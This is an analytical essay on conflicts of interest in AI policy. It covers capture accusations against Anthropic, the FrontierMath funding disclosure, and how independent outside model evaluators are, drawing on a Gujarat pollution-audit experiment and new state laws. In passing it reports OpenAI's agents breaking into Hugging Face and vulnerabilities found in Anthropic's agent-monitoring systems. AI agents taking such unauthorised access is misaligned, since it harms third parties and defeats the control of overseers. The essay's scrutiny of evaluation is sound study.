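The counts show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changes policy. The interviewer showed them a list of channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the interviews lack the industry's perspective.

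Most public accusations of capture are that big companies want strict rules to keep out small rivals. The interviewees mostly feared the opposite, that companies would get weak rules or none. Two of them separately brought up the French developer Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, had lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU's AI Act. Only three talked about companies using AI rules to affect competition, and one of them said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

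Most of the interviewees didn't think US policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that it was. They report this even though it makes their subject look less urgent. They do less well on disclosure, because they say that gifts from supporters of RAND, a research organisation, paid for the work but don't name the donors.

They also observe that accusations of capture can be self-serving. Their examples include 2023 statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

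### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation came on 14 October 2025 from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Replying on social media to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

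Amodei answered publicly a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also said that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard to a different law in each state.

The exemption is good evidence against the simplest form of Sacks's charge, because a company that wanted to use paperwork to hurt start-ups would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them. Anyone can confirm the exemption by reading the law, whereas Sacks offered no evidence in his post that start-ups had suffered.

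A subtler form of the charge may still hold. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that it costs them little and forces competitors to match them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic had already done in 2023. The law could still be good for the public, in which case it wouldn't be capture.

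The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), by Eric Miller, made the case at greater length, in response to an essay in which Amodei proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It argued that only rich companies could afford the tests and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with complicated rules. The argument is weak for start-ups that train frontier models, since they already spend far more on computing than a test would cost. It is stronger for the many small firms that build products on open-weight models, because they would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic if the rules stopped the release of those models.

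Miller predicts who would leave the market, so his argument could be shown wrong. The article is weaker on disclosure because it describes him only as "a technology and regulatory adviser", so readers can't tell whether any of his clients compete with Anthropic.

LeCun made a similar accusation in November 2025, after a US senator reacted with alarm to Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 campaign. He told the senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and who were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He was right that the report lacked evidence outsiders could check, but that doesn't show why Anthropic published it. LeCun also had a stake, since Meta had released many open-weight models and he was about to start a company to develop an alternative to the kind of model Anthropic sells. But he had been saying the same thing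 since 2023, so his new company can't explain it.

Sacks's charge of "fear-mongering" also implies that Anthropic's warnings go beyond the evidence. Outside tests largely supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos's ability to build exploits, but its 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002 remains unexplained. The charge therefore fits the GTG-1002 figure much better than the Mythos claims.

### Warnings before a share offering

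In early June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. According to Daily Sabah, both were also warning about AI that could design its own successors and had floated the idea of an industry-wide slowdown. Gary Marcus said the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", intended to address a public backlash against AI.

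Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, made the familiar argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a dangerous technology looks powerful to investors. Serazio quoted Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone and saying "this is not a marketing stunt". Serazio answered that a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement.

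That is correct, but it also makes Serazio's theory very hard to test, because no warning could count against it. He says that such warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so by his account even Coxon, who had just given up his job, was helping to sell the product. Serazio would have a stronger case if he showed that frightening statements raise a company's valuation. They might lower it, since they also suggest future lawsuits and regulation.

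The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Daily Sabah noted that OpenAI had been calling since 2023, three years before the filing, for an international body with the power to limit AI's growth. The share offerings therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the companies were also raising private money in 2023 and may still have wanted to impress investors.

Marcus's theory is easier to test, because it predicts promises with conditions that ensure the company never has to give anything up. Anthropic's June proposal fits that prediction, since it would suspend frontier development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition few people expect to be met soon. But a sincere company would ask for the same condition if it believed pausing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence against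 Marcus's theory, because OpenAI didn't wait for anyone else to act.

In 2024, Marcus accused OpenAI of hiding a real danger in its biology study, and in 2026 he accused it of using talk of a slowdown as marketing. In the second case he doubted the companies' promises rather than the danger, so he wasn't quite making the mistake of treating every statement as proof of guilt, though it could look that way. His argument would be stronger if he said what a sincere promise would look like.

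A share prospectus may help distinguish legitimate advocacy from biased analysis, because US law makes companies liable for misleading investors in one. If Anthropic told legislators that its products might soon threaten humanity but gave investors only routine warnings about competition, that would be a bad sign. Finding the graver warning in the prospectus too would prove little, since lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

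### People who play danger down

Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, and it loses sales when the US government restricts exports. In spring 2025 Anthropic argued for tighter controls and wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". Customs officers had reported both methods, but for ordinary computer parts rather than the large systems that train AI.

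In May of that year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. In December, US prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. Huang's claim meets the last of the six criteria because it was clear enough to be shown wrong. But he expressed far more confidence than a seller can have about where its chips end up. Anthropic also had an interest in the dispute, because export controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

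Meta does better on disclosure. In a 2024 letter in favour of open-weight AI, Mark Zuckerberg explained how it would benefit Meta, which doesn't depend on selling access to its models. He was less careful when he argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could inspect them. Inspection makes ordinary software safer partly because its developers can send out fixes, but nobody can fix a model that a criminal has already downloaded, or stop him from removing its safeguards. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns about superintelligence. Under Directive 203, analysts should explain such changes, and he did so, though only briefly.

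The White House has mostly failed to hold rivals to the same standard. Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous" based on tests that found no backdoor. Two weeks later, Sacks accused an American company of fear-mongering. An official could defend treating China differently because Chinese law lets the government compel companies to help it, but a claim about what a model does would still need as much evidence.

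Sacks had also said in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because AI hadn't begun to improve itself rapidly. This was a fair reading of that summer's evidence, but the forecast was about later years, so it was too early to call it wrong. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is well short of the explosion some people had predicted, but it is a reason for Sacks to revise his claim. By Douglas's test, whether he revises it is the best evidence of how he formed it.

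Others play danger down by asking for more proof. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI start-ups, and in 2023 it promised to fund political candidates who shared its views on technology. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but Casado's rule doesn't account for how bad a missed danger would be, so it would require the same standard of proof for a risk of spam as for a risk of plague.

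### The authors with undisclosed ties

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy multiplied in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced models. Transformer noted that many of the people making them were critics of the bill. The article by Bommasani and colleagues appeared on 24 September, five days before the governor vetoed the bill.

Casper and colleagues reported that five of the article's seventeen authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president for AI research. The other four, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux, had co-founded AI or data companies, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. The original article lists only universities and research institutes as affiliations. In October 2024 its authors added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations", without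 saying which authors or what affiliations.

The authors don't appear to have answered the accusation directly. But they included a long statement of interests when they published a revised version of their argument with some new colleagues in July 2025. It covered Li, Liang and Stoica, though not Varoquaux or Pineau, who had left Meta by then. It also listed ties for authors whom Casper and colleagues hadn't counted, such as part-time work at Meta and consulting for Nvidia. The original count of five could therefore have been too low, though some of these ties may have begun after the first article.

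The omission mattered more than it would have in a technical paper. The article contained no data, so much of its persuasiveness came from its signatories' standing, and a legislator who saw a list of universities would have taken them for disinterested academics.

Nothing in the case shows that the ties changed the argument. Twelve of the authors weren't on Casper and colleagues' list, and the article favoured more transparency from developers, which those companies might not have welcomed. Casper and colleagues went too far when they called the ties "conveniently hidden", because Pineau's job at Meta was public knowledge.

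They also printed a recent statement about AI regulation beside old ones about tobacco and climate change, and invited readers to guess which was which. The statements do sound alike, but that can't show whether the AI researchers had good reasons for doubt or wanted to delay a law, because people in either position ask for more evidence in much the same words.

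## Does independent evaluation remove the sponsor's influence?

A sponsor's stake can bias even honest work, so many critics want outsiders to do the assessments. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. But an evaluator that is independent of a developer in one respect can still depend on it in another.

Suppose the developer that wanted to know whether its model could help criminals attack hospitals brings in an outside firm. Its influence over the answer depends on how far it controls six things:

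- which firm does the work;
- the firm's pay;
- access to the model, the records and the staff;
- the question the firm has to answer;
- what the firm may publish;
- the evaluators' next jobs.

A developer that chooses its evaluators and can keep failed evaluations secret can get a misleading result even if every evaluator is honest. As a hypothetical example, suppose five honest firms use different methods, each misses a serious flaw 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can try one firm after another until one passes the model, without disclosing the failures, a flawed model will get a pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five firms had to test the model and publish their results, at least one would catch the flaw 99.97% of the time, though they would also raise more false alarms between them.

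Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* recounts how banks shopped around like this before the 2008 financial crash. They paid credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and if one agency refused a package the top grade, they took it to a more compliant one. The government had certified the agencies, but that didn't prevent the problem.

A developer can influence evaluators by controlling their access to models, much as it can by controlling their pay, because an evaluator who embarrasses the developer may not get the next model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that researchers who designed an evaluation without controlling the computing, data, funding and model access were never more than partially independent. This follows partly from their definition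 of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a provider's permission.

Evaluators' job prospects are an easily overlooked source of influence. An evaluator who hopes to join the developer next year has a reason not to embarrass it now, even if the developer pays her current employer nothing.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when companies no longer choose their auditors or control their pay. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory hired its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories and published the results in 2013.

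About half the factories kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee meant to cover the cost of a proper audit. Engineers also repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

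Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some firms audited factories under both sets of rules and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

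The factories responded by polluting less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest, and the dirtiest factories made the biggest cuts.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Back-checks might have accounted for most of the effect, since an auditor who expects someone to repeat her measurements has a reason to be truthful whoever pays her.

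### Could AI regulators copy the experiment?

Random assignment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one at random for each new model. Few groups are qualified, and they specialise in different things, but even a draw between two would stop a developer from choosing the more lenient one.

Paying evaluators centrally would require a levy on developers and a body to distribute the money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) includes "funding intermediaries" among the bodies that might oversee AI evaluation. Developers would still provide the money, but no evaluator would need to please a particular developer to get paid.

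Back-checks might work better for AI than for factories because a second team can rerun a test on the same saved version of a model, whereas the smoke from a chimney changes from day to day. The developer would have to keep that version and let the second team use it.

Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where engineers measured a physical quantity. Nobody has a reliable instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is, and rewarding two evaluators for agreeing with each other could reward them for making the same mistake.

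Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding it. If a developer writes its own danger threshold, a randomly chosen evaluator may honestly test a model against a threshold that suits the developer. And if nobody can act on an unfavorable report, more accurate reports may not make models safer.

### What happened with FrontierMath?

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, original mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI said its new o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous best was about 2%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions hadn't mentioned.

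Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. After one contributor complained publicly in January 2025, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal.

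Epoch then published details of what OpenAI owned and could see, and set aside 53 of the 300 problems as a *holdout* whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't get. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on the holdout, it may have had unfair help.

A holdout this small can reveal only a large advantage. If a model's true solve rate were 25% on both sets, the difference between its two scores would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points from chance alone. A model that scored 25% on the 247 exposed problems and 15% on the holdout might therefore have had no unfair help.

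In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was different from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had a newer set of problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the benchmark. But even without training on it, a developer with the solutions could use them to choose which version of a model to release, which would make that version's score too high.

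The December result looked more independent than it was. Outside mathematicians had written the problems, but OpenAI had paid for them, had access to most of the answers and ran the test itself. If readers had known this, they could have waited for Epoch's own test before relying on the 25% figure, so the late disclosure did harm even if the score was accurate.

### Who chose OpenAI's assessors?

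In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like" access.

Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, criticised the companies' plans in Garance Burke's Associated Press story *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). In Burke's paraphrase, he noted that the companies weren't calling for more oversight by CAISI but were promising to create their own audit criteria and choose who would grade them.

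The point about CAISI doesn't fit OpenAI well, since the company had spent the summer asking the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. The rest of the criticism has held up. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published the four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to follow five days before the story appeared. The principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

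Stosz has interests of his own as head of governance at Transluce, which joined OpenAI's programme seven weeks after his criticism appeared. He also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and helped write its standard, AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires adequate access, computing power and time, and lets evaluators control their scope, methods and presentation. None of those conditions specifies who selects or pays the evaluator, so a developer could choose its own evaluator and still meet them.

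Embedded evaluators had done some work before the September promises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later carried out the 11-week review of Anthropic. In OpenAI's new programme, Transluce planned to begin its six-week pilot in early December, and Apollo planned to send six people for four months.

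### How independent are they?

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms unusually clearly. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

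Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because developers' internal use of AI is one of the main reasons for embedded assessments. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the full findings.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If someone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

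Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firings might discourage other employees from speaking either way.

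OpenAI also controls much of what the evaluators study. METR can set its own priorities, but only while studying OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The article also suggests that Goodfire's project resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. It cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea, which counts in its favour, but a possible buyer can still influence a company.

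Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes many of these objections. It discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI. The facts support most of its criticism, but the headline goes too far, because the evaluators have kept some important rights. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

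These rights help readers judge what it means when a report leaves something out. Like Milgrom's salesman, OpenAI will find it harder to hide a bad result if the public learns when it refuses a request. But evaluators can't ask for a document they don't know exists, so frank conversations with employees are valuable.

### What do the new laws require?

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, the first US state framework for classifying and regulating IVOs. A state agency will decide which organisations qualify, and a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, SB 813 doesn't require any developer to use an IVO.

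California's approach should keep out incompetent evaluators, but developers can still choose among the rest. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan acknowledged that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require the leading developers to accept embedded evaluators.

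Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from 2028 will require large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with parts of the law. The developer hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The developer also writes the safety framework that the law makes it publish, so an auditor might find full compliance with a framework that requires very little.

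The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC noted that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators or what access they would get.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Compulsory? |
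|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Yes |
| AEF-1 standard | Left open | Left open | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for its computing | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The client, after the state decides who qualifies as an IVO | Usually the client, under a contract | No duty to get an evaluation |
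| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, as the auditor's client | Yes, from 2028 |
| White House accord | The company | Not settled | No |

None of the AI arrangements copies Gujarat's random assignment or central payment. Connecticut's pilot programme gets closer by giving the state, rather than developers, control over who evaluates AI systems and what they assess. The state can select up to five independent verification organisations to assess systems against standards it has set.

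The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. Frequent assessments would help evaluators keep up with new models, but would also make them more dependent on repeat business if developers could switch evaluators between assessments.

### Do non-profits and governments have better motives?

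If developers no longer choose and pay their evaluators, whoever does so instead gains influence. AVERI, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage, campaigns for outside audits. Its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage expects insurers to demand audits before they cover businesses that rely on AI, so the AI Underwriting Company may gain if AVERI succeeds.

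Philanthropic grants can influence evaluators too. Adan and colleagues treat grant money as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the grant. This is reasonable at the start of a three-year grant, but in the third year, an evaluator who wants a renewal may worry about what the funder wants to hear, much as an auditor worries about keeping a client.

METR and other non-profit evaluators get more attention when they find something alarming, but a developer may then be slower to invite them back. Like developers, they therefore have reasons both to exaggerate danger and to play it down. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake. They want IVOs to examine everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, and all four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which could benefit from a larger role for evaluators.

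These interests don't discredit anyone's findings, but they do make it risky to rely on one evaluator or one funder.

A government agency could choose the evaluators instead, but CAISI has to promote American AI and UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill. A draft bill in Congress would make CAISI the main body that licenses IVOs. If politicians could threaten an evaluator's licence, they could influence its findings without changing any tests. Choosing evaluators at random from a public list would leave less room for this pressure, though someone would still have to decide who goes on the list.

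### Do outsiders know enough?

Developers can reply that outsiders lack the knowledge to assess their models properly. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this argument. The outside team couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. It also had so much material to review in six days that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often unreliable.

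Poor access caused many of those problems, and the developer controlled the access. When METR's employee could test Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, they needed only three weeks to find vulnerabilities the company had missed. Anthropic's staff presumably knew far more about the system, but they had built it, and people often overlook flaws in their own work.

Still, independence can't make a bad test accurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are a good guide to a model's behaviour in other settings. An independent evaluator can be wrong for the same reasons as a developer. Similarly, the CIA greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles even though it had no missile purchases of its own to justify.

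Developers also have legitimate secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them a narrow right to remove sensitive information from reports, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions. They also recommend that developers provide any information evaluators request or explain why they can't.

The developer knows its systems, which is a good reason for its engineers to help evaluators, explain the systems and correct factual errors in a draft. The engineers could do this without the developer choosing or paying the evaluators. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production already work on site, and they also need to learn from the people they inspect.
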